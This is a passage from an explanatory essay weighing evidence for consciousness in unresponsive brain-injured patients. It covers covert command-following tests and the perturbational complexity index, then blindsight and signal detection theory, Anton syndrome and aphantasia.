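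The 241 patients included 101 in the minimally conscious state minus, who already showed other signs of awareness, and 32 of these passed. Among the 140 in a coma or vegetative state, 28 passed, or one in five, so Hawkins is mistaken in reading the overall result as one in four vegetative patients. Of the patients with traumatic brain injuries, 36% passed, compared with 9% of those whose brains had lost oxygen, usually because the heart had stopped. The pass rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which had recruited different kinds of patients and used different tasks.

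The other 112 patients could visibly follow commands or communicate, so a good test should have detected nearly all of them. It detected 43, or 38%, partly because the centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. Imagining tennis on cue for several minutes also requires more memory, attention and persistence than squeezing a hand. Even among healthy volunteers, detection rates ranged from 70% to 100%.

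If the test misses so many people, the true share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands may be well above 25%. There is a standard way to correct for this. Let *p* be the true share, *s* the share of able patients whom the test detects, and *f* the share of the others whom it wrongly counts as able. Then

observed share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and rearranging gives

*p* = (observed share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

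If *s* is 38%, as in the visibly responsive patients, and *f* is 5%, the error rate that researchers conventionally accept, then *p* is (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.38 − 0.05), or about 61%. Of 100 unresponsive patients, 61 could follow commands. The test would detect 23 of them and miss 38. It would also wrongly count 2 of the remaining 39, for a total of 25 positive results.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

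| Share of able patients detected (*s*) | False positives (*f*) | Corrected share (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 5% | 61% |
| 38% | 10% | 54% |
| 38% | 14% | 46% |
| 70% | 5% | 31% |
| 25% | 5% | 100% |

The figure of 38% is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from people who could follow commands visibly, and they may differ from unresponsive patients who can follow them only in their heads. If the unresponsive patients are more severely injured, they may tire faster or drift in and out of wakefulness, so the test would miss more of them and the true share would be higher than 61%. But some may be unresponsive mainly because an injury has cut off their ability to move. They might think more clearly than a patient who can squeeze a hand only now and then, so the test would detect them more easily and the true share would be lower than 61%. The groups also had a different mix of tests.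 A larger proportion of the unresponsive group had only EEG, and patients who had only one test passed far less often than those who had both functional MRI and EEG.

The 61% figure is also not an estimate of how many patients are conscious. Nearly all these tasks begin with spoken instructions, and a person with severe aphasia could be awake and in pain but unable to understand them. Jan Claassen, one of the study's authors, described unpublished data on this in an interview in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *One in Four Brain-Injured Unresponsive Patients Show Signs of Hidden Consciousness*. Conscious patients with brain injuries were less likely to pass if they had trouble understanding speech, even though they could respond to commands given in other ways. His group is developing tasks that do not depend on language.

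The 5% for false positives is also an assumption, and recent evidence suggests that it is too low for some methods. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published analyses on EEG recordings from hospital patients who had received no command. Seven analyses gave false positives for 0% to 7% of patients, and the other three for 14% to 23%. For one of those three, the share of patients with at least one false positive rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

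One of these three analyses, which compares the strength of brain rhythms between imagery and rest, is among the EEG methods that Bodien and colleagues cite. It treated several estimates from the same command as independent, which made chance differences look more reliable than they were. After fixing this error, Gorenshtein and colleagues got positive results for under 1% of new patients and could still detect real imagery in most recordings from people who had had strokes. They had to rebuild the analyses from published descriptions and code, and they caution that their results do not show that any patient in the original studies was a false positive. But if the false-positive rate were 23% and everything else stayed the same, the corrected share would fall from 61% to about 13%.

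Most positive results are probably not mistakes, because they predict recovery, which random errors would not do. Hawkins cites a study by Claassen's group in which patients who followed commands covertly soon after their injury were over four times as likely to be functionally independent a year later. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, a 2026 review of a more portable method that measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull, describes a study in which 7 of 50 patients with no behavioural signs of awareness followed commands. These seven were also more likely to do well.

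Gorenshtein and colleagues describe both the European and the American recommendations on these tests as weak. The European recommendation is to consider them as part of a broader assessment, and the American one allows them when the bedside examination is ambiguous. British guidance, which Bodien and colleagues also cite, is that more research is needed before doctors use them routinely. Only 28% of the experts in the survey by Schnakers and colleagues used tasks that require the patient to follow instructions.

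A failed test should count for little in any of these systems. Hawkins mentions a woman who failed an imagery task in the scanner, later recovered enough to talk, and said that she had understood the task and tried to do it. *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness* describes another patient who could follow commands at the bedside and passed on EEG but failed on functional MRI. Hawkins therefore argues that doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious and strongly consider pain relief for all of them, whatever the recordings show. This is a sensible rule for treatment because it would be so bad to ignore someone in pain, but it isn't evidence of what a particular patient experiences.

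### From following a command to having an experience

Owen and colleagues concluded in 2007 that their patient was "consciously aware". Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain, and separately Daniel Greenberg, objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the patient's brain activity automatically. Hearing a word can trigger brain activity without the listener being aware of it.

Owen and colleagues replied that automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. Their patient's activity lasted for the full 30 seconds, until the cue to rest, and occurred in areas used to imagine movement and places. Greenberg had suggested a direct test using sentences that mention tennis without asking for anything. Owen's team tried this on a healthy volunteer, with sentences such as "The man played tennis", and found no sustained activity in those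 areas.

The researchers tried these sentences on only one volunteer, and not on the patient. The reasoning test provides a better control. Every puzzle contained both "face" and "house", so hearing the words alone could not produce the right answer. Nor could their order, since "the face precedes the house" and "the face is not followed by the house" both mention the face first but have opposite answers. The man's brain activity depended on what the whole sentence implied, which a reflex to single words cannot explain.

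The harder objection is that the patient follows the instruction without experiencing anything. Nachev and Husain argued that activity shows that something is present only if researchers have also shown that the activity cannot occur without it. Owen and colleagues called this demand impossible to meet, since it would take an infinite number of experiments. They are right if the demand is for proof. A weaker demand is that researchers have looked for sustained command following in subjects who lack experience and failed to find it, but nobody knows how to identify such subjects. Researchers can check whether someone in a dreamless sleep imagines tennis on request, but a failure would not show that the lack of experience was responsible, because a sleeper does not take in the instructions either.

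The best argument that the patient has conscious experience is a comparison with other people. Healthy volunteers generally say they consciously experience imagining a game of tennis. When the patient is asked to imagine the same thing, her brain responds in much the same way for the same length of time. If she had raised her hand when asked, few doctors would have doubted that she was conscious. It would be odd to accept a raised hand as evidence but reject the imagery, which takes more sustained effort. Someone can still doubt both, but that doubt applies to every other person and isn't specific to evidence from brain scans.

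This argument is much weaker for patients whose brains merely respond to speech, because a brain could distinguish speech from noise without the person making any use of the difference. Some patients' brain activity differs when they hear language rather than meaningless noise, yet they show no sign of following instructions. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, a 2019 review, treats them as a separate group for this reason.

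Cognitive motor dissociation extends the findings from the aphasia cases. A patient can lose nearly all voluntary movement and still be able to reason, and probably still have experiences. However, these tests can't distinguish someone who has experiences but can no longer reason from someone who has no experiences, because both would fail.

### Measuring the brain's response to a magnetic pulse

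To find such a person, researchers need a measure that does not require the patient to understand or do anything. One candidate is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They start from the idea that every experience comes as a whole and is one of a vast number that the person could have had. So they expect a conscious person's brain to produce a response to a disturbance that is widespread, because distant areas affect each other, and varied, because those areas do different things.

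The researchers hold a magnetic coil against the head and deliver a pulse that directly activates a small patch of cortex. They repeat this a hundred times or more while EEG electrodes record the response, and average the recordings. They use the average to estimate which parts of the cortex were active at each moment in the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. The result is a table with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. Each cell is 1 if activity was significantly above its usual level and 0 otherwise.

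They then compress the table, much as a computer compresses a file. The compression algorithm reads through the entries and counts the new patterns it meets. A table that repeats itself contains few, and an irregular one contains many. The score is

PCI = *c* × log₂(*L*) / (*L* × *H*)

where *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *H* is the entropy of the entries. If a share *q* of the entries are 1s, *H* is −*q* log₂(*q*) − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). Dividing by *L* × *H* allows for the fact that a large table, or one with a more even mix of 1s and 0s, would contain more patterns by chance alone. A table with its 1s scattered at random would score about 1.

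A low score can arise in two ways. In one volunteer in deep sleep, a moderate pulse produced a brief response near the coil and a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse produced a large wave across the brain, but the areas responded in much the same way, and the score was only 0.23. When the volunteer was awake, the moderate pulse set off a changing sequence of activity in many areas and gave a score of 0.51.

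Casali and colleagues found scores of 0.44 to 0.67 in 32 healthy people who were awake, and 0.12 to 0.31 in people in deep sleep or under one of three anaesthetics. Two locked-in patients, who could communicate with their eyes, scored 0.51 to 0.62. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) calibrated the index on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious, either at the time or after waking. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error.

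The most informative people in this group were dreaming or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive while they have vivid experiences. They did not react to their surroundings, but they scored above the cut-off and later described what they had experienced. So the index does not simply measure whether someone is awake and responding.

The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off to fit these same people. It also depends on memory, because the researchers counted people as unconscious under anaesthesia if they reported nothing on waking. Some of these people might have had experiences and forgotten them, and calibrating against more reports cannot rule this out.

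Patients who were not part of the calibration provide a fairer test. The index was above the cut-off in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%). Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the procedure in Moscow and found high scores in 11 of 12. Two members of the original group took part, so the replication was not fully independent, but the people who calculated the scores did not know the diagnoses. These rates are much higher than the 38% for imagery tasks, but the imagery tasks test for command following in people known to be capable of it, while the PCI tests for consciousness in people whom doctors believe to be conscious from their behaviour.

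Among patients diagnosed as vegetative, 9 of 43 in the first study and 4 of 11 in the second scored above the cut-off. The four in the second study did no better on the bedside scale than the low-scoring vegetative patients. Six months later, the researchers could trace three of the four. One had improved to a minimally conscious state, and two had not changed.

If one of these patients also fails every imagery task, he or she may well still be able to reason, because the tasks fail to detect most people who can do them. Aphasia could also produce the same result in someone who reasons as well as S.A. and G.S. do. The failures are therefore weak evidence that the patient has experiences but cannot reason, which is the dissociation that command following cannot reveal. A high score combined with repeated failure would be better evidence if the tasks did not use language and the patient was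 clearly awake each time.

The score might also be high in a brain that could support experience but is not doing so. Casarotto and colleagues write only that such patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness", not that they are conscious. Everyone in the calibration group who scored high and could be asked had been having experiences, which is some reason to think these patients are too. But none of those people had an injury severe enough to leave them permanently unable to communicate. It is uncertain whether the same cut-off applies to a brain with large parts missing, and even more uncertain whether it applies to cortex that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the body.

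## Blindsight and denied blindness: when sight and the report of sight disagree

Unresponsive patients cannot say what they experience. People with blindsight can, but what they say seems to conflict with what they can do.

Most signals from the eyes to the cortex arrive first at the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Each side of V1 handles the opposite half of the visual field, so someone who loses the left side of V1 goes blind in the right half of the visual field of both eyes, a condition called hemianopia. Doctors map the blind area by flashing small lights in different places while patients look straight ahead and press a button for each light they see.

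### The first experiments

Lawrence Weiskrantz, a psychologist then at Cambridge, removed V1 from a monkey named Helen, who afterwards seemed completely blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey doubted this because a second, much older pathway from the eyes to the midbrain was still intact. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey recalls sitting with Helen and offering her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around a complicated arena, avoiding obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor.

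Helen could not say whether she saw the peanuts. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to find something similar in people, in 1973. Their patients said they saw nothing in the blind area but could locate a light there when asked to guess where it was.

A year later Weiskrantz and his colleagues described D.B., who was blind in the left half of his visual field after damage to his right V1. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises the experiments. D.B. was only slightly accurate when he moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, but much more accurate when he pointed, especially when the light was larger. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance.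 Weiskrantz's group named the ability "blindsight".

*Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* (2007) reports that D.B. detected certain stimuli better in his blind area than people do with normal vision. But he probably did not perceive shapes there. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), notes that D.B. could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or say whether two letters were the same. He may have told X from O by the direction of their lines.

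The other famous patient, G.Y., lost nearly all of his left V1 in a traffic accident when he was eight. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. In some experiments he could almost always tell which way a stimulus was moving. In another, a black disc flashed during one of two short intervals and he had to say which. At two places in his blind area, when he knew where to expect the disc, he was right on 98% and 97% of trials.

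### A mouse under a blanket

D.B. and G.Y. did not always say that nothing was there. D.B. told X from O by a "feeling" that the stimulus was "jagged" or "smooth". G.Y. compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background and to "a mouse under a blanket". After one experiment, he said he had imagined flicker but not seen it. Another of Weiskrantz's patients, E.Y., could reach for a light that he said "looks like nothing at all".

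Weiskrantz distinguished type 1 blindsight, in which the patient reports no awareness of any kind, from type 2, in which the patient feels that something happened but denies seeing it. Both types can occur in one person. G.Y., for example, reported awareness of fast, high-contrast movement more often than of faint or stationary patterns.

Some patients may still have some working V1. Metal clips in D.B.'s brain prevented researchers from mapping his injury properly, and he later reported afterimages and seemed to recover some real sight. The neuropsychologist Alan Cowey remarked that it would be ironic if D.B., whose case led to the discovery of blindsight, did not have it. Researchers have mapped G.Y.'s injury much better, which is one reason so much of the debate is about him.

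### How caution can look like blindness

In 1983 Campion, Latto and Smith argued that blindsight might just be weak vision in a patient who is reluctant to report seeing something. Signal detection theory shows how this could happen.

On each trial, the visual system provides evidence that a stimulus is present. The amount varies randomly, so there is some evidence even when the screen is blank. Plotted over many trials, the amounts form one bell curve for blank trials (the noise) and another, further to the right, for trials with a stimulus. The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion, *k*, is the amount of evidence the subject requires before saying "yes", and it can move without any change in d'.

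Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its average. If *k* is measured from the average of the noise, then

share of stimuli reported = 1 − Φ(*k* − d')

false alarms = 1 − Φ(*k*)

In a forced-choice test, the stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the subject has to pick one. He needs no criterion, because he can just choose the interval with more evidence. Each interval has its own noise, so the difference between them is noisier than either by a factor of √2, and

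share correct in forced choice = Φ(d' / √2)

Suppose d' is 1. Then the subject picks the right interval about 76% of the time, however cautious he is. His answers to "Did you see anything?" depend heavily on his criterion:

| Criterion (standard deviations above the noise average) | Stimuli reported | False alarms | Correct answers, if half the trials are blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
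| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 0.6% | 53% |

With the strictest criterion, he misses 93% of the stimuli and scores close to chance. He has the same evidence in both tests and differs only in being more cautious in one of them. A researcher who compared the two percentages might wrongly conclude that he was guessing correctly about things he could not see.

G.Y. was this cautious. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured his criterion at 1.867 standard deviations above the neutral point, which lies midway between the noise and signal averages. For someone with a d' of 1, that is about 2.4 standard deviations above the noise average, and he would report only about 9% of the stimuli.

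The theory describes the evidence that controls G.Y.'s answers. That evidence could be conscious or unconscious, so the theory does not imply that he saw the stimuli and did not report them.

### The case for degraded conscious vision

Phillips argues that blindsight is conscious vision. He holds that patients experience whatever they can discriminate in the blind area, but so faintly and strangely that they usually decline to call it seeing.

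The wording of the question strongly affects what patients report. In 2001 Stoerig and Barth asked G.Y. to press a button when he saw something, and he hardly responded to lights in the blind area. When they asked him to press when he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same lights across large parts of it. Weiskrantz had found much the same with E.Y. We would expect this if the patients had weak experiences and were unsure what to call them.

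Phillips also points out that awareness and accuracy tend to go together. Zeki and ffytche tested G.Y. on moving stimuli in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks he either reported no awareness and performed at chance, or reported some awareness and did better. In a smaller group of blocks he did better than chance without reporting awareness, but boredom may explain the lack of reports. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that he sometimes gave up on the awareness question during these very long sessions.

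G.Y.'s descriptions also fit his abilities. He says he has no sensation of colour in the blind area, yet in one experiment he told red from blue 92% of the time. When he closed his eyes and opened them after the colour had appeared, his accuracy fell to 48%, which is chance level. He was probably responding to how abruptly something changed, and red and blue may have differed in how much they stood out. Someone who experiences only that a region stands out, with no shape or colour, could reasonably say he sees nothing there.

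G.Y. may also have had reasons to deny seeing. Researchers have flown him around the world to study him as a man who responds without awareness, and he reads what they write about him. According to ffytche and Zeki, he originally described his experiences in visual terms and only later began to call them feelings. Other people with damage to V1 are less reluctant to say they see. Two patients, G.N. and F.B., almost always said confidently that they saw the stimuli, and their criteria for saying so were only slightly cautious.

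*Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (Phillips, 2021) adds that a theory with only conscious perception should be the starting point, because we already need conscious signals and response criteria to explain ordinary vision and should not add unconscious perception unless we have to. This argument is weaker than the others. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the brain processes some visual signals without any experience, and such a signal could plausibly sometimes influence a guess.

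### Aware of what?

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. They defend blindsight for a narrower set of cases, mainly faint patterns that are stationary or move slowly.

Their first objection is that being aware of *something* does not explain how a patient knows *what* it is. A vague feeling that an event occurred might explain why G.Y. presses a button, but not how he knows whether a line was vertical. He might have learned to notice side effects, such as his own eye movements. Michel makes the same point against research on healthy people in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*. Peters and Lau showed volunteers two intervals, one of which sometimes contained no pattern, and asked them which way the pattern tilted in each. The volunteers then bet on one of their two answers. Whenever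 they could judge the tilt better than chance, they also tended to bet on the interval with a pattern, which seems to show that they were conscious of it. Michel replies that glimpsing a greyish blob would be enough for a good bet, so the volunteers could still have perceived the tilt unconsciously.

Michel and Lau's second objection comes from a study in which researchers made the stimuli weaker on G.Y.'s good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness of 43% of the stimuli on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers for the blind side, so he was not simply more cautious on that side. But his bets there matched his accuracy less closely from trial to trial. He seemed to know that he was generally good at the task without being able to tell which answers were right.

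Third, they argue that the brain may have its own criterion. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, yet we do not have faint experiences of elephants all day. Perhaps a signal produces an experience only when it passes a perceptual criterion, and damage to V1 leaves this criterion far too high for the weak signals that remain. The patient's "no" would then be an accurate report. A high perceptual criterion would produce exactly the same pattern of answers as caution, so we cannot tell from the table above which of the two is responsible.

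Phillips had anticipated much of this. He replies that equal accuracy does not mean equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, and a driver who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. They give the same answer but have different experiences. Similarly, G.Y. may be more cautious about the stranger experiences on his blind side. It is also not obvious why the perceptual criterion would move when an experimenter says "aware" instead of "see".

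The traffic light example is a good answer to the argument from 43% and 3%, but the reply about wording shows only that G.Y. had experiences he did not call seeing. Phillips also needs to show that G.Y. experienced the very feature he was judging. This is plausible for movement, which G.Y. describes, but there is much less evidence that he experienced a faint stationary pattern.

### G.Y.'s stationary patterns

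The results with stationary patterns were also the hardest to explain by caution alone. In *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997), Azzopardi and Cowey measured G.Y.'s sensitivity with yes-or-no questions and with forced choice, using a method that removes the effect of his criterion for saying yes. If he was only being cautious, the two measurements should have agreed, as they did in healthy volunteers. But his sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice.

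A year later, Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, repeated the comparison with both stationary and moving targets. The difference appeared again only for the stationary ones. So caution alone could explain G.Y.'s results for moving targets but not for stationary ones, at least if his criterion stayed constant.

Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that it did not. If the criterion drifts from trial to trial with a standard deviation of *v*, the drift acts like extra noise, and a researcher who assumes a fixed criterion will measure

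apparent d' = d' / √(1 + *v*²)

If the true d' is 1 and *v* is 1, the apparent d' is only 0.71. Forced choice has no criterion to drift, so it would still give a d' of 1. The same signal could therefore produce both results.

Both sides accept that this may have happened but disagree about why. Phillips suggests that people learn to keep a steady criterion from long experience, and that G.Y. has little such experience because he relies on his good side in everyday life. Michel and Lau object that this should make his criterion unstable for movement too. Phillips could reply that G.Y. makes more everyday use of movement on his blind side, but Michel and Lau know of no evidence that he does. They propose instead that people anchor their criterion to what they experience. G.Y. experiences movement, so he has an anchor for it, but he has none for stationary patterns.

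Michel and Lau's explanation fits the difference between moving and stationary targets better. However, it would also work if G.Y. experienced stationary patterns much more faintly than movement, since a faint experience would be a poor anchor. The 1997 result rules out ordinary faint vision combined with a fixed, strict criterion, but it does not show that G.Y. experienced nothing.

### Asking in finer steps

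If patients report faint experiences as no experience, researchers could give them more possible answers. The Perceptual Awareness Scale has four: no experience, a weak glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear one. Its designers took these categories from scales they had asked healthy volunteers to devise.

Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, were the first to use the four-step scale with a blindsight patient, a 31-year-old woman, G.R. They showed her triangles, circles and squares. When she could answer only "seen" or "not seen", she said she had not seen 26 of 33 shapes in the blind area, but she named 12 of these 26 correctly. On the four-step scale, she was more accurate when her experience was clearer, just as on her good side. Overgaard and colleagues concluded that her vision was degraded but conscious.

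The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Someone guessing among three shapes would get at least 12 of 26 right about 12% of the time, so it is not certain that G.R. had blindsight.

*Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) reports a larger test on S.L., a woman who had lost all of V1 on the left. She completed 320 trials for each of five features. When she said she had guessed, she was right 57% of the time about orientation, 60% about colour, 61% about contrast and 55% about the direction of a moving bar, all significantly above chance. In a second experiment with the four-step scale, she beat chance only when she reported at least some awareness.

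Phillips cites this, and it seems to support him strongly, but Michel and Lau point out that S.L. was at chance on four of the five features, even though she reported awareness on more than half of the trials. Her guesses about those four were no longer successful, so the scale cannot have revealed any awareness behind successful guesses. The scale is also hard to interpret. Overgaard and colleagues define a weak glimpse as knowing that something was there but having "no idea what it was", so a patient who reports a weak glimpse and then correctly says what it was may be showing the unconscious perception that Michel and Lau have in mind.

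Garric and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a 2019 study. They showed patients an X, an O or nothing, and had them rate their experience on a five-step scale with an extra answer, "I felt something", for experiences that were not visual. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, a 2024 review, reports that four patients rated trials with a letter differently from trials without one, although they could not say which letter it was. Garric and colleagues called this "blindsense".

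Phillips (2020), in *Making sense of blindsense*, replies that noticing something without being able to identify it is unsurprising. More strangely, three of the four also seemed unable to say whether a letter was present at all. Phillips looked at the raw data for two of them. Neither ever said "yes" when there was no letter, and between them they said "yes" to only one of the letters they were shown. d' can't be estimated properly from so few positive answers. They may have been sensitive to the letters but extremely cautious about saying "yes", and the scale gave them a less demanding way to answer.

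A recent case suggests a different reason why a patient might not report a stimulus. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) tested eight people with damage to the brain's visual pathways. One of them, a 63-year-old man called P4, did not respond to any target in his blind area. But his pupils, blinks and tiny eye movements changed when stimuli appeared there, so the researchers interviewed him. He said that he sometimes felt "movement" or "vibration" there, or sensed something like television static. He had assumed that these sensations came at random.

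The researchers then asked him to press a key whenever he had any such sensation. He responded to 54% of the targets and never when there was no target, which surprised him when he was told. P4 had experiences but did not know that they had anything to do with the screen, which is not quite the same as being cautious about reporting them. A patient like him could be classified as having type 1 blindsight in any study that asked only what he saw.

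He also had to say which way each target was turned, and he was right on 34 of the 54 he responded to, slightly better than chance. He described these answers as "instinct" and spoke of an electric charge coming down his finger. He felt the movement but guessed the orientation, so P4's results support Phillips on movement and Michel and Lau on orientation. Since he gave no answers for targets he did not feel, we cannot tell whether he could have guessed their orientation too.

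His eye responses contradicted what he said, but this would not happen with every patient. In six of the eight patients, eye responses agreed with what the patients did and said. One woman blinked and moved her eyes in response to stimuli she almost never reported. Either she perceived them unconsciously or she had experiences she did not mention, so the original problem remains.

There is still some evidence for blindsight without any experience. *Lights from the Dark* (Bollini, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who could identify the orientation of moving patterns better than chance but reported no perceptual experience. I think most people with blindsight experience more than they say, but probably not every feature they can guess correctly.

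### Blind patients who say they can see

Patients with Anton syndrome show the opposite mismatch. They have gone blind, usually after strokes that damaged the visual cortex on both sides, but they insist that they can see. They may walk into furniture, describe clothes that the doctor is not wearing, and blame their mistakes on poor light or the wrong glasses. Neurologists call this kind of unawareness anosognosia. It also occurs with paralysis, when a patient maintains that a motionless arm works.

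It is much easier to understand how someone could be unaware of partial blindness than of total blindness. *Visual Field Test With Gaze Check Tasks* (2021) concerns a patient who did not know they had hemianopia. A blind area can have no appearance at all, like the space behind one's head, rather than looking black. A person who keeps moving their eyes may not notice that part of the scene is missing.

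One possibility is that the patient has no visual experience and falsely believes otherwise. Bumping into a table would ordinarily correct this belief, but the stroke may also have damaged memory or the ability to check beliefs against evidence. Second, the patient may have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight. In 1995 Georg Goldenberg and colleagues argued for this explanation in the case of a woman who had lost almost all of V1 on both sides but could still form visual images. Third, the parts of the brain that produce speech may receive no signal that vision has failed, so the patient gives a plausible answer to the doctor's question.

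These explanations make different predictions. If the patient mistakes mental images for sight, what she "sees" should depend on what she hears and touches. She might report a bunch of keys when someone jingles them, but not when someone holds them up in silence. If only her speech is at fault, she should feel her way along the wall even while saying that she can see. A patient who walks confidently into the wall seems to believe that she can see. The explanation need not be the same for every patient, and one person could have both mental images and a false belief about them.

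Blindsight and Anton syndrome together form a double dissociation between visual discrimination and the claim to see. D.B. could discriminate stimuli that he denied seeing, while patients with Anton syndrome claim to see but cannot discriminate anything. The two cases form a double dissociation between discrimination and experience only if we believe both D.B. when he said he saw nothing and the patient with Anton syndrome when she says she sees the doctor's tie. If she only falsely believes that she sees it, then a sincere report of experience can be wrong, which makes it harder to treat D.B.'s report as conclusive.

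### From guessing to reasoning

Even if blindsight is completely unconscious, it is much simpler than reasoning. Patients judge whether a line is vertical or which way a spot moved, usually because a researcher has told them to guess. Some respond without this prompting. A man known as T.N., who had damage to V1 on both sides, walked down a corridor full of obstacles without help, but avoiding obstacles is not inference either.

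One experiment did require a very small inference. Persaud and Cowey showed G.Y. a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his blind area and asked him to say where it was *not*. If it was in the upper part, the correct answer was "lower". On his good side he did this easily when the pattern was clear. On his blind side, with a high-contrast pattern, he wrongly chose the pattern's actual position 62% of the time, compared with 64% when he was asked to choose that position. The word "not" therefore made almost no difference to his answers.

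Persaud and Cowey took this as proof that the information was unconscious. Phillips suggests instead that G.Y. may have followed the rule "pick the stronger side, unless I actually see the pattern, in which case pick the other", but had such a strict criterion for seeing that he hardly ever judged that he had seen it. On either account, G.Y. could use the pattern's position to guide a guess but did not use it as a premise, even for a one-step inference. In Block's terms, he did not have full access to it.

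Patients can reason about their guesses, though. *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, a philosophical discussion, observes that they tend not to form beliefs about the blind area until they learn that their guesses are reliable. It argues that this is entirely rational, because their deficit is in perception and not in thought. Once G.Y. knows his record, he can think, "I guessed up, and I am usually right, so it was probably up." This is a good inference about something he may not have experienced, but its premise is his guess, which he was fully aware of making.

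## Normal test scores with a reported loss of inner experience

G.Y. was blind in only half of his visual field, and he could do only simple tasks in the blind half. Other patients say they have lost a whole kind of inner experience, yet still score normally on demanding tests. If their reports are accurate, people can do these tests without the experiences that usually come with them.

### The surveyor who lost his mental images

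M.X., a retired building surveyor in Edinburgh, had always thought he was unusually good at picturing things. He could recall fine details of buildings he had surveyed, and he enjoyed replaying recent events before falling asleep, as if watching a film. When he was 65, a cardiologist cleared his blocked coronary arteries. Carl Zimmer (2010) reports that M.X. felt a "reverberation" in his head and a tingling in his left arm during the procedure. Four days later, M.X. realised that he saw only darkness when he closed his eyes.

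Adam Zeman, Sergio Della Sala and their colleagues described him in *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010). They gave him the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, on which people picture scenes such as a rising sun and rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal sight). His ratings indicated almost no imagery. But he knew which letters have a tail below the line, and whether Tony Blair has light-coloured eyes. According to Zimmer, he did as well on questions about famous faces as a comparison group of ten architects. He could also describe Edinburgh landmarks in detail, though he said he did not see them in his mind.

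This condition is now known as aphantasia, and between 1% and 4% of people have it, most of them for as long as they can remember. M.X.'s report is especially valuable because he remembered having mental images and said he had lost them. Someone who says they have never had mental images might actually have them but expect an "image" to be something more vivid.

The brain scans also suggest that something had changed. When M.X. looked at famous faces, his brain activity was much like the controls'. When he tried to picture the faces, regions towards the back of his brain were less active than in the controls, and frontal regions were more active.

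M.X.'s correct answers are less impressive because a person can know that "g" has a tail without picturing it, just as they know that Paris is in France. To find out whether he could manage without images, the researchers needed a task that is hard to do by recalling facts.

### Why turning a shape takes time

The usual test is mental rotation. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental rotation of three-dimensional objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings each. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into a bent arm. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape, but one was turned relative to the other. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation would make them match. The volunteers pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

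They made few mistakes, but they took longer when the two objects were further out of line. For matching pairs, the average time was roughly

time = 1 second + angle / (60° per second)

so a pair that differed by 60° took about two seconds and a pair that differed by 120° took about three. It made no real difference whether the object was turned in the plane of the page, like a clock hand, or in depth, like a revolving door. The volunteers said they imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could turn it only so fast. A real object turning at a steady speed would produce the same straight line.

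Other processes might also make response times rise steadily with angle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery* describes the objection that people compare the shapes part by part instead of rotating a whole image. Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes during the task and argued that response times rise because the eyes must move between the pictures more often. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, adds that people blind from birth also show the effect, presumably because they imagine handling the object. A steady rise with angle is therefore some evidence that a person is mentally turning something, though not necessarily a visual image.

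### Cubes and letters

Zimmer writes that M.X. judged every pair of cube figures correctly and took about the same time whatever the angle between them. He told the researchers that he had matched individual cubes and angles by eye. He could do this because both figures stay on the screen until the person answers.

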